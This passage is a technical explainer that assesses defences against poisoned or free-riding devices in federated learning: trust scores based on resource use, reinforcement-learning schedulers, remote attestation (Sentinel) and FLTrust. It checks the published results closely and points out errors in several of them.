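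Even with this correction, a device's trust can rise when a second resource becomes abnormal, because the average includes only abnormal resources. A device that runs its processor at 100% and uses a normal amount of memory scores 0.61. If it also goes slightly over its memory limit, with a proportion of 0.98 for memory, its trust rises to 0.80. Taking the lowest proportion instead of the average would avoid this.

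### What the scheduler tries to maximise

The scheduler uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices. In Rjoub and colleagues' design, the state lists each device's trust score, free resources and time needed to run the model. An action is a choice of which devices receive a training task.

The reward for choosing a device rises with its trust and with the amount of its resources that the task uses. From this, the server subtracts the cost of sending and running the model, divided by the highest cost. If the task needs more time or resources than the device has available, the positive part of the reward is zero, and the server still subtracts the cost. The total reward is the sum over all devices.

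Because the formula multiplies trust by resources, a powerful device with low trust, such as a hijacked TV box, could outrank an honest sensor with fewer resources. Ignoring the other terms, a device with a trust of 0.9 and 5 units of resources scores 4.5, while one with a trust of 0.5 and 10 units scores 5.

The reward also ignores the accuracy of the shared model. If a device with a high trust score poisons every round, the reward stays the same, so the scheduler does not learn to avoid the device and cannot correct the mistaken score. Other designs use evidence from the updates in Q-learning, the technique described below. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) and *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries* (Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues) both do this.

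### Q-learning and its neural version

Choosing the device with the highest immediate reward can be short-sighted, for example if it drains a battery that the server will need later. Q-learning therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the server can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. After each action, it revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

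Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and η sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 10, the reward is 4, the best next action is worth 12, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted value of the next action is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.48.

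The scheduler usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. Without these random choices, it might keep passing over a device that has become useful.

Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, which is impossible for a large fleet because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 devices out of 1,000. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the values of the actions. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target, R + γ × max Q(s′, a′). A second copy of the network, with its own parameters, supplies the Q values in the target.

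### Why double Q-learning reduces overestimation

The maximum in the target tends to be too high because it favours actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose two devices are each worth 5, but the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. At least one estimate is 6 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 5.5. With ten such devices, the highest estimate averages almost 6. Each inflated value then becomes part of the target for an earlier state, so the error spreads.

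Double Q-learning uses one network to pick the action it rates highest and another to estimate that action's value. If the two make independent errors, the second network's rating of the chosen device averages 5, the correct value. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted this idea to deep networks in 2016 by using the two networks that a DQN already has. Since one is an older copy of the other, they share some errors, so some overestimation remains.

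DDQN-Trust takes its name from this double version. Both the 2020 paper and its 2022 successor report that the method outperformed an ordinary DQN and random scheduling. The successor also combined it with four ways of merging updates, and FedProx gave the highest accuracy of the four. The COVID-19 study describes an ordinary DQN instead.

This problem may not need reinforcement learning. Rjoub and colleagues justify it by the server's uncertainty about devices it does not control, but the server calculates the trust scores and monitors the resources itself, and the total reward is a sum over devices. A simple rule that ranked the devices by expected reward and took the top 50 would do just as well unless one round's choices affected later rounds. The COVID-19 study does not compare the DQN with such a rule.

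Reinforcement learning is more clearly useful when the server cannot calculate a choice's result in advance. *An Optimization Method for Non-IID Federated Learning Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* also uses double Q-learning, but its scheduler learns to choose clients based on their losses, so that the model reaches a target accuracy in fewer rounds.

### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In the study's scenario, each IoT device has an X-ray scanner and is assigned to an edge server. The server trains a model on public data, then sends it to the selected devices for further training. Edge servers also compare their models and adopt the one with the lowest loss, a step referred to in the study as transfer learning.

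Rjoub and colleagues simulated 1,000 devices, with hardware ranging from one processor core and 1.75 gigabytes of memory to eight cores and 14 gigabytes. Even the weakest device was far more powerful than a typical sensor. The server chose the top 50 devices in each iteration.

| Scheduler | Trust score | Transfer learning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Yes | Yes | 0.915 | 0.967 | 0.958 |
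| DQN | Yes | No | 0.901 | 0.946 | 0.922 |
| DQN | No | Yes | 0.842 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| Round robin (devices take turns) | Yes | Not stated | 0.798 | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| Random | Yes | Not stated | 0.764 | 0.821 | 0.791 |

The top F1 score must be an error, because a precision of 0.915 and a recall of 0.967 give an F1 of 0.940. The other four scores match their precision and recall to within rounding. Correcting the error reduces the benefit of trust from 0.080 to 0.062. The study also swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives, so the precision and recall columns may be the wrong way round. If they are, F1 is unaffected, but the best model missed 8.5% of COVID-19 cases instead of 3.3%.

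The round-robin and random schedulers both used the trust score, so their low scores do not show what happens when a server ignores trust. Both did worse than the DQN that did not use trust. The table's only evidence that trust helps is the comparison between its first and third rows, and it has no error bars.

The reason trust helped is also unclear. The study describes no malicious devices, and its conclusion leaves model poisoning and label flipping to future work, so the higher F1 cannot be attributed to keeping attackers out. Trust may have helped the server avoid devices that lacked the resources to train properly, but the study does not test this.

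The dataset is also too small to give each device the stated batch of 128 images without repeats. That would take 128,000 images for 1,000 devices, but the dataset has only 2,905: 219 of COVID-19, 1,341 of healthy lungs and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. Each device would get about three. Fifty devices would together hold about 145 images, barely more than one batch, and only about 11 of those would show COVID-19. Either the devices reused images many times or the batches were much smaller than stated. Much of the final accuracy may also come from the server's initial training on public data, before any device took part.

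The study measures savings in time. The DQN with trust took 257 milliseconds, compared with 361 without trust, 407 for round robin and 597 for random selection. The study's chart gives similar numbers in seconds, so the unit is uncertain, but the ratios suggest that adding trust cut the time by 29%. This reduces waiting but not necessarily computation, because the server still picks 50 devices per iteration. Rjoub and colleagues acknowledge that their full system has a relatively high computation time, mainly because edge servers exchange models.

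With 50 devices, the reported average reward was 143 for the DQN with trust, 131 for the DQN without it, 67 for round robin and 61 for random selection. The scheduler learned to do what its designers had rewarded, but this is not evidence of a safer model, because the reward includes the trust score.

### Does normal resource use mean honest training?

Label flipping does not change how much work a device does, because the number of training steps does not depend on the labels. This explains why DDQN-Trust's score failed against label flipping in Chahoud and colleagues' test.

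Model poisoning can take very little extra computation. A device can reverse and enlarge its update with one multiplication per parameter. Training on 600 examples for five epochs takes at least 3,000 times as many multiplications, so the attack would not show in the device's processor use.

Adding poisoned data takes more work, but often too little to stand out. In the attack on DÏoT, for example, a poisoning rate of 20% increased a gateway's traffic by only a fifth. If the gateway's processor use also rose by a fifth, from 40% to 48%, the Z-score in the earlier example would be only 1.3.

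A device that has been dishonest from the start also sets its own baseline. If a free rider has never trained and its processor use has always been around 5%, its median is 5%, its Z-score stays near zero and its trust remains at 100%. Devices with factory-installed malware, like the TV boxes, would have no clean period for the server to compare against. The score is better at detecting sudden changes, such as a phone that trains honestly for weeks and then stops. An attacker could avoid detection by changing its resource use gradually, so that the median moves with it.

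The readings may be false. A server can measure bandwidth by counting what it sends and receives, but it relies on software on the device to report processor, memory and disk use. An attacker who controls that software can report any number. Remote attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of the program a device ran, could make these reports more credible.

A free rider could even produce true readings by running a pointless calculation instead of training. This would not help a device that skips training to save power, but it may still work for one that skips training because it lacks usable data.

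Honest devices can lose trust for reasons unrelated to training. A doorbell camera may use more processor time and memory than usual on a day with many visitors, and a phone may install an update halfway through a round. If the server avoids these devices, it loses their data, and the data from the camera's busiest day may be the most useful for training.

Resource monitoring is therefore better at finding idle, overloaded or recently changed devices than at finding poisoners. It could still save work, since an overloaded device is likely to become a straggler.

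### Comparing devices with one another, and rating the servers

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, including Wahab and Mourad, use a different baseline in *Enhancing Mutual Trustworthiness in Federated Learning for Data-Rich Smart Cities* (2024). Their server compares each device with a sample of clients that have already trained models with similar resource requirements, so a device can no longer set its own baseline.

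The server sorts the sample's readings for each resource and finds the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up, Q1 and Q3. The gap between them is the interquartile range, or IQR. Standard practice sets the limits at

lower = Q1 − 1.5 × IQR and upper = Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

If Q1 is 30% and Q3 is 50%, the limits are 0% and 80%. Even a device that did nothing would pass, because its use cannot fall below zero.

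These limits are even wider when the devices differ more from one another. The simulated devices had processor capacities between 50 and 1,000 million instructions per second. If their use were spread evenly over the same range, the limits would be −425 and 1,475, and no device could fall outside them. The method therefore needs a sample of very similar devices.

The published algorithm has several errors. It gives the lower limit as Q1 + 1.5 × IQR, which is always above Q3, so most of the sample would count as underusing the resource. It divides the limit by the use, which works for overuse but gives underusing devices a trust above 1. It also assigns a trust of 0 to a device with no abnormal readings, whereas Rjoub and colleagues assign 100%. The researchers probably ran a corrected version, because a server following these rules would prefer the worst devices.

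The other change is that devices also rate servers, since a dishonest server could expose or misuse their data. When a device meets an unfamiliar server, it asks its neighbours for advice. Each neighbour predicts whether the server is trustworthy, using a decision tree based on its own past dealings with servers. The device then combines the predictions using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain evidence, and gives more weight to neighbours whose earlier advice matched the final verdict. If two neighbours with credibility scores of 0.8 and 0.6 both recommend a server, the combined belief that it is trustworthy is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.92. Neighbours that collude could still mislead the device, a problem that Wehbi and colleagues leave to future work.

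Devices then apply to servers in order of preference. A server accepts applicants until it has enough, then replaces its least trusted client whenever a more trusted one applies. The aim is a stable match, in which no device and server would both prefer each other to their current partners.

The experiments used 200 devices and two servers that each needed 20 clients. When 80% of the devices were untrustworthy, each server chose an average of 2.68 untrustworthy clients, compared with 16.06 under random selection. Together, the servers therefore chose about 35 of the 40 trustworthy devices. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at about 72%. With random selection and plain averaging, it fell to nearly 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

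These are the strongest results for resource-based trust, but they do not show that dishonest devices can be detected from their resource use. Wehbi and colleagues do not describe how the untrustworthy devices behaved. The collapse under random selection suggests that these devices did real damage. Since the trust score measures only resource use, they must also have used abnormal amounts of resources, unless the simulation assigned their scores directly. Either way, Wehbi and colleagues assumed a link between dishonesty and resource use instead of testing it. A fairer test would include devices that flip labels but otherwise train normally.

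Quartiles are reliable only while fewer than a quarter of the readings are corrupted in the same direction. With 80% of the fleet untrustworthy, most readings in a random sample would have come from untrustworthy devices and defined what was normal. The server must have had a cleaner sample, which would mean that it already knew some trustworthy devices. The tests compared the scheme only with random selection using plain averaging, so it is unclear whether it would beat a median or a trimmed mean in a fleet with fewer attackers.

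### Adding explanations to the trust score

Rjoub, Elmekki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Dynamic Deep Q-Network for Federated Learning scheduling policies on IoT devices*, return to one-sided selection and focus on tasks with strict time limits. They combine a variant called Dynamic-DQN with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains individual predictions. LIME makes small changes to a model's input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple model to show which parts of the input mattered most. *Explainable trust aware selection of autonomous vehicles* describes a similar combination of LIME, a trust metric and deep Q-learning for choosing vehicles.

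The purpose is to let the server assess trust in real time and make the assessment easier to interpret. Rjoub and colleagues report lower latency and better energy management and scaling than conventional reinforcement learning and simpler scheduling rules. These efficiency gains do not show that the system resists poisoning.

Explanations could still help operators correct false alarms. An operator who saw that a doorbell had lost trust because of one afternoon of heavy processor use could restore the device. But an explanation cannot show whether the readings were true, so if a device misreported its resource use, the operator would see a clear explanation for an undeserved trust score.

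## Checking that the device ran the prescribed training (Sentinel)

A hijacked device can misreport its resource use, so in remote attestation a protected part of the device measures the other software and signs the result. A remote server then checks the signature and the measurements.

### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the general design in *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The device has a target environment, the software being checked, and an attesting environment, which measures that software and holds a secret signing key. A verifier compares the signed measurements with reference values from a trusted source. In federated learning, the server can be the verifier.

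In a simple case, the server sends the device a random number, called a nonce. The attesting environment computes a hash of the training program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. It then signs the hash and the nonce together. The signature ties the result to a known key, and the nonce prevents an attacker from reusing a result from before the program was altered.

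The attesting environment could itself be compromised, so devices often build a chain of measurements. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the device, which then measures the operating system, and so on. Nothing on the device can check the read-only code, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust whoever made it.

A correct fingerprint does not guarantee that the program ran correctly. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes two attacks that leave the program's code unchanged. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker exploits a memory bug to make the program run instructions in an order its author never intended. In a data-only attack, the program follows a permitted path, but the attacker changes a value in memory, such as the number of times a loop repeats. Detecting these attacks requires a record of what the program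 does while it runs.

### What Sentinel records

Sentinel, a system from Virginia Tech designed for military and other critical networks, applies this idea to local training (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*). The training program runs in the ordinary part of the processor. A recorder runs in Arm's TrustZone, a trusted execution environment (TEE) that the hardware isolates from everything else.

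Before deployment, the developer instruments the training code by adding instructions that notify the recorder of important events. The server later checks three kinds of record.

| Recorded during training | What the server checks |
|---|---|
| Jumps, function calls, returns and branches | The path matches the one the training program should take |
| Learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset | They stayed read-only throughout training |
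| Loss, gradients and model weights | Each came from the proper step, so only the optimiser changed the weights |

At the end of the round, the recorder signs everything together:

σ = Sign(H(CF, CV, δ, ch))

Here H is a hash, CF is the control-flow record, CV is the record of variables, δ is the update and ch is the server's challenge for that round. The server rejects the update if the signature is wrong or any check fails.

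Suppose client C from the first example reverses its update and multiplies it by ten. If it does this before the recorder signs, the record shows that something other than the optimiser changed the weights. If it does so after signing, the update no longer matches the signature. A free rider also fails the check because it has no record of training, and running a dummy calculation would leave the wrong record.

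The server lacks the data to repeat the training, so it depends on the instrumented code sending the recorder accurate notifications. Zhang and colleagues therefore have to trust the instrumentation and the privileged software that protects the device's memory, as well as the TEE. An attacker who controls the operating system could disable that protection and send the recorder a plausible sequence of events, so Sentinel is suited to defending against an attacker who exploits a bug in the training program, but not one like the TV-box maker, who controlled the whole device from the start.

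### Tests against four attacks

The experiments used 100 clients, 30 rounds and two image datasets, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran on one server and three Raspberry Pi 5 boards, so most of the clients must have been simulated. Two attacks redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and two replaced the honest update with a harmful one. One attack of each type planted a backdoor, and the other tried to ruin the model.

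The next table shows the backdoor's success rate (%) when each client's data covered only half the classes. FLTrust is a defence that compares each update with one the server computes itself.

| Attack | Dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious optimiser | FashionMNIST | 18.4 | 99.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Malicious optimiser | CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
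| Replaced update | FashionMNIST | 70.5 | 99.8 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Replaced update | CIFAR-10 | 67.8 | 99.9 | 69.0 | 26.5 | 0.0 |

Krum did worst partly because the attacks were designed to defeat it. Sentinel's zeros are less informative than they look, since all four attacks involve exactly the behaviour the recorder is designed to detect. The zeros are also surprising because, even without a backdoor, a model that misclassifies 35% of CIFAR-10 photos, as this one did, would be expected to put about 4% of all the photos in any given wrong class. Perhaps the researchers tested only a few inputs, or counted every rejected update as a failed attack. The researchers do not say how many of the 100 clients were malicious.

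Zhang and colleagues also claim that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under the attacks meant to ruin the model. Their results support this in five of eight settings, but in the other three, all on CIFAR-10, the median did slightly better. Their figure of 88.5% for Krum on CIFAR-10 under attack is probably an error, because no other method exceeds 69%.

The Raspberry Pi tests cannot establish that the recorder is safe from a hijacked operating system, so they are better read as a measurement of overhead. According to Trusted Firmware-A's *Raspberry Pi 5*, the documentation for a widely used Arm firmware, the port to this board "isn't secure" because ordinary software can access all the memory.

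### Attestation against a wasted round

Each run in the next table trained on 256 examples for one epoch. MobileNetV3 is an image classifier designed for phones, the CNN is a smaller image classifier, and the LSTM classifies film reviews.

| Model | Time without attestation | Time with attestation | Extra memory | Report size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, FashionMNIST | 15.71 s | 18.70 s | 12.6 MB | 119 KB | 6.3 ms |
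| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 4.4 MB | 119 KB | 6.2 ms |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 1.8 MB | 16 KB | 2.7 ms |
| LSTM, IMDB | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 3.0 MB | 10 KB | 2.1 ms |

Attestation therefore makes training take 9% to 20% longer. If ten clients each train MobileNetV3 on 256 CIFAR-10 photos for five epochs, the round takes 760 seconds of device time, and attestation adds about 150 seconds. A wasted round uses about as much device time as attesting five rounds.

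At 20% overhead, attestation saves work overall if it prevents the loss of more than about one round in six. If each attack also sets the model back by two and a half rounds, as client C's did, the break-even point falls to about one round in 21. With ten malicious clients in a fleet of 100 and ten clients drawn per round, 67% of rounds include an attacker, well above the one-in-six threshold, so attestation saves work under plain averaging. With one malicious client, 10% of rounds include an attacker, and attestation saves work only if the attacks set the model back. These estimates assume that attestation catches every attacker. They also leave out the work attackers spend on training, which attestation cannot prevent because the server receives the report only after training ends.

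Verification takes the server milliseconds, far less time than scoring updates takes in Tusar and Sazid's method. Sentinel instead leaves most of the work to the devices, and honest devices must do it in every round. Zhang and colleagues did not measure energy use.

The reports could also become large. For MobileNetV3, they grow by about 0.46 KB for each example processed. If that rate held, a client training on 600 examples for five epochs would send a 1.4 MB report, about a fifth of the upload for McMahan and colleagues' larger digit recogniser.

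Memory is a bigger obstacle. Attestation added less than 1% to memory use, but training alone used between 0.6 and 1.5 gigabytes, far more than most sensors have.

### Telling a rare device from a manipulated one

Krum and the median can only compare updates with one another, so they may mistake an honest doorbell among cameras for an attacker. Attestation instead gives the server evidence of how the device produced its update. The server can then accept the doorbell's update if it ran the prescribed training, however unusual its data are, and reject the same numbers from an attacker who didn't run that training.

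This judgement doesn't depend on the other clients, so attestation does not need an honest majority. If 90 out of 100 clients manipulated their updates, the server could still identify the other ten, provided the protected hardware worked.

However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence can reveal a great deal about a device's software and its users. An attacker who learns that a device runs weak firmware can target it more easily.

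### False data that enters before training

Sentinel makes the dataset read-only after loading it, so it can detect an attacker who changes the data in memory during training, but not labels that someone flipped in the file beforehand. Its design therefore doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' claim that it mitigates data poisoning as well as model poisoning, since they define data poisoning as training on carefully crafted datasets. None of the four attacks they tested involved labels flipped beforehand, and they acknowledge that Sentinel does not directly defend against attacks on sensors or their inputs.

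The attack on DÏoT would therefore succeed even if every gateway produced a valid report.

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, take the opposite approach and check the data instead of the training. Their clients are water plants that jointly train an intrusion detector. Readings from a plant have to obey physical laws, such as conservation of mass in a tank:

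A × ΔL = (inflow − outflow) × Δt

Here A is the tank's cross-section, ΔL is the change in water level and Δt is the time between readings. If a tank of 2 square metres gains 10 litres a second and loses 4, the level should rise by 1.5 centimetres in five seconds. A fabricated record in which the level falls by a centimetre fails the test. The plant uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its data pass the test without revealing the readings.

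The rules rejected none of 25 honest datasets. On two of the three test systems, they rejected every fabrication that broke the relations between sensors. In a harder test, three of ten plants put recorded attacks into their training data and adjusted them to satisfy the rules. The check still prevented 78% of the resulting loss in attack detection (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

Unlike Sentinel, this method does not check the training itself, so a plant could prove that one dataset is sound and then train on another. Proving the entire training in zero knowledge would prevent this, but Nijsse and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding, at billions of arithmetic constraints per training step. Sentinel could prevent it with less computation if its report identified the dataset that had passed the physical check. Doorbell footage doesn't follow a comparably simple physical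 law, so most household devices would still need another way to detect false data.

### Keys, chips and unprotected devices

Attestation also depends on trusting whoever installs the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the key or the manufacturing process can forge evidence. A manufacturer that ships hijacked devices, as Videostrong did, could install the keys itself and use them to sign false evidence. A server would need keys certified by someone independent of the device maker, such as the chip supplier, but the manufacturer might still load its own code into the protected area.

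TrustZone's isolation can also fail. *TrustZone Intermezzo* (sigma star, 2026) showed that common configurations of one family of NXP chips let the ordinary operating system read memory that TrustZone should have protected.

Many devices have no suitable protection. DASYA's *Trusted IoT DEVICES*, a project page from the IT University of Copenhagen, argues that code on IoT devices deserves much less trust than code on phones or cloud servers, and that a smaller training program would be easier to secure. A server that required attestation would lose the data from unprotected devices. If it exempted them, it would have to judge their updates by statistics, and attackers would have a reason to pose as unprotected devices.

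### Handing training to a gateway

A device too weak to train can delegate the work to a stronger machine. *SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In full delegation, a sensor sends its data, sometimes encrypted, to a gateway, edge server or cloud service, which does all the training and produces the update in the sensor's name.

In partial delegation, the sensor runs some of the model's layers and sends their output to the stronger machine. That machine runs other layers and returns the gradients the sensor needs to update its own layers. In a U-shaped version, the sensor keeps both the first and last layers, so its labels never leave the device.

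Alkharsh and colleagues audited 29 such systems, 10 with full delegation and 19 with partial. They looked for evidence that a result belongs to the current round, that the machine did the prescribed work, and that failing a check affects whether the server accepts the update. Only WW-FL fully supported all three. In WW-FL, each client splits its data into encoded shares, and several servers train on the shares without seeing the data. This protection fails if too many servers collude. Only two other systems, Zkfhed and VerifyVFL, fully supported the check on prescribed work. The audit relied on published descriptions, so some systems may do more than their papers report.

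The audit also found little evidence that delegation suits weak devices. None of the 29 papers reported both the device's peak memory and its communication, and only two tested the complete process on constrained IoT hardware.

Alkharsh and colleagues then tested partial delegation themselves. A Raspberry Pi 4 held data from wearable sensors and used the U-shaped version to share the training of a small activity recogniser with a workstation. The workstation added an authentication code to each reply, computed from the message, the round, the state of the model and a secret key it shared with the Pi.

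Attackers without the key failed in all 24 attempts to alter, replay or misplace a message. The researchers then had the workstation cheat 180 times, by doing only part of the work, reusing old results, reversing gradients or substituting other results. The Pi accepted all 180 replies because the workstation had the key and could authenticate false results. Reusing old results cut the workstation's computation by a median of 56%, which would give a commercial provider a reason to cheat.

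Keeping the labels on the Pi did not keep them private either. A simple classifier could identify the wearer's activity from the gradients that passed through the workstation, with 92% accuracy compared with 8% for guessing among 12 activities. The Pi also sent more than three times as much data as when it trained alone, and each round took 1.34 seconds instead of 0.87. Delegation makes more sense for models that do not fit on the device. A version with 2.7 million parameters, for example, could not train within 64 megabytes of memory.

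Delegation therefore shifts trust from the sensor to the machine that trains for it. If one gateway trains for 20 sensors in a fleet of 100, an attacker who hijacks the gateway controls 20% of the updates, even if none of the sensors is compromised. But the gateway is only one machine to attest, and it is more likely than a sensor to have protected hardware.

Where attestation is unavailable, Alkharsh and colleagues suggest giving the same job to several machines and accepting the result only if they all agree. This works if at least one machine is honest and the training is deterministic, meaning that the same data and starting model always give the same result. Using two machines doubles the computation and exposes the sensor's data to a second party.

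## Weighting each update by its agreement with the server's own (FLTrust)

A server that cannot verify how a device trained has to judge the update itself. Krum and the median compare clients' updates with one another, which fails once most of them are malicious. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each update with one the server computes by training on a small dataset it knows to be clean. The server gives a client's update more weight the more closely it points in the same direction as the server's own.

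### How the server scores an update

Cao and colleagues call the server's data the root dataset. It usually had 100 examples in their experiments, few enough for an operator's staff to collect and label by hand.

In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset while the clients train on their own data. Let g₀ be the server's update and gᵢ the update from client i. Each is a list of changes, one per parameter, and can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. The server first computes the cosine similarity of the two arrows:

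cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ × ‖g₀‖)

The dot product gᵢ · g₀ multiplies the two changes to each parameter and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of an arrow. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server sets negative values to zero to get the trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

It then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages the results, weighted by trust:

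g = Σᵢ TSᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

Finally, it adds g, multiplied by a step size, to the global model.

In the following example, the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). Client B sends client A's update multiplied by −10.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0.80, 0.60) | 89% |
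| B (opposed) | (−16, −12) | −0.80 | 0 | Not used | 0% |
| C (nearly perpendicular) | (1, −10) | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.10, −1.00) | 11% |

The merged update is (0.72, 0.42), whereas a plain average would have been (−4.47, −6.93).

Every update with a nonzero weight is less than 90 degrees from the server's, so the merged update is too, and it is never longer than the server's. This holds even if most clients are malicious. A client gains nothing by exaggerating its number of examples, because FLTrust ignores that number. But the server cannot tell from the score whether client C, whose update is roughly perpendicular to the server's, is an attacker or an honest doorbell in a fleet of cameras.

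If a free rider returns the model unchanged, its update has zero length and FLTrust's formula divides by zero, so the server needs a separate rule for that case. A free rider that submits the previous round's average change could earn a positive score, since successive rounds often move the model in similar directions.

Cao and colleagues tested what each step contributes, using handwritten digits:

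| Version | Error with no attack | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% |
| Negative scores kept | 28% | 94% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 94% |
| Long updates shortened, short ones left alone | 6% | 6% |
| Server's own update included in the average | 7% | 94% |
| Server trains alone on the root dataset | 21% | Not applicable |

Shortening only the long updates did almost as well as full rescaling. It may be the safer choice where free riders are common, because it does not magnify a tiny update from a client that did almost no work.

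### The original results and later tests

Most of the 2020 experiments used 100 simulated clients, 20 of them malicious, and a root dataset with the same mix of classes as the clients' data. The test closest to IoT used sensor readings from the phones of 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. With six malicious clients, the most damaging attack raised plain averaging's error from 3% to 32%, while FLTrust's error never exceeded 5%. FLTrust also cut a backdoor's success rate to 1%, from 81% under plain averaging.

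FLTrust withstood 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset, under an attack designed against it. Cao and colleagues also report a limit of 90% for one version of the digit dataset, but elsewhere give only "over 40%" for the same data under that attack.

The FLTrust paper also proves a limit on how far the final model can be from the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a simple (strongly convex) learning problem, one training step per round, and root data drawn from the same distribution as every client's data. The limit grows roughly with √(d / |D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples. A model with ten times as many parameters would need about ten times as many root examples for the same guarantee.

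FLTrust has performed worse in later tests. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, built on code from one of FLTrust's designers but reached only 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% in 2020. They suspect the gap comes from an undisclosed starting model or a missing preprocessing step. Their version's accuracy fell to about 32% under two attacks that had lowered the original's by at most two points. In Sentinel's tests, backdoors succeeded against FLTrust 5% to 50% of the time.

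### Trust scores measured in 2026

*Federated Art Chase* reports FLTrust's scores, which help explain what it does to a malicious client. A provider trained an image classifier on 40,000 sketches, then had ten clients adjust its last layer over 50 rounds. That layer holds 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters. The root dataset was 1,000 sketches left over from the provider's own training, so the provider didn't have to collect new data for it.

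To plant a backdoor, each malicious client added a small white pattern to a fifth of its sketches and relabelled them as donuts. The table shows the results after 50 rounds, with scores averaged over all rounds.

| Malicious clients | Honest score | Malicious score | Malicious share of weight | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | None | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
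| 1 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 | None | 0.25 | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

All ten clients had a positive score in every round of every run, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. Across this attack and a label-flipping one, honest clients' scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 (roughly 65 to 68 degrees from the server's update), and malicious clients' scores averaged 0.16 to 0.29 (roughly 73 to 81 degrees). The gap is narrow because most of a malicious client's data are clean, so its update mostly agrees with the server's.

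With scores this close, attackers keep a good deal of weight. If five malicious clients score 0.25 and five honest ones 0.40, the malicious share is

(5 × 0.25) / (5 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40) = 1.25 / 3.25

or about 38%. The measured share with five malicious clients was 27% for the backdoor and 40% for label flipping, compared with 50% under plain averaging.

Yet the backdoor barely worked until every client was malicious. The reduced weight probably explains only part of this. Plain averaging gave three malicious clients 34% of the weight, and the backdoor worked 22% of the time. FLTrust gave five malicious clients 27%, but the backdoor worked only 4% of the time. The study attributes the difference partly to rescaling, which stops a poisoned update from gaining influence through its magnitude. However, the success rate with five malicious clients was still rising, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0%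 in round 50, so longer training might have strengthened the backdoor.

FLTrust also stopped the label-flipping attack in which three clients held most of the circles. The share of circles that the model misclassified as donuts fell from 12.6% to 0.8%. When all ten clients flipped their labels, the share was 97.8% with or without FLTrust.

These results come from favourable conditions. The root dataset and the test images came from the same source, the attackers did not adapt to the defence, and each setting was tested only once. Attackers who know how a server scores updates can tailor their attacks to it, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

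### Why scoring saves no device work in the current round

Like the other aggregation rules, FLTrust acts only after clients have trained and sent their updates, so it neither reduces nor adds to their work in that round. A server could use its trust scores to choose clients in later rounds.

The server does the extra checking, which requires it to train on the root dataset in every round. In *Federated Art Chase*, the server trained on 1,000 examples per round in addition to the clients' 12,310, and a 50-round run took 6.4% longer. The only other work is one comparison per client, so 5,000 clients require 5,000 comparisons instead of the 12.5 million that Krum needs.

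FLTrust can still reduce the total work if it prevents damage that later rounds would have to repair. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust under attack converged about as fast as plain averaging with no attack, so honest devices did not have to train for extra rounds to make up for the attackers.

### When the root dataset does not match the fleet

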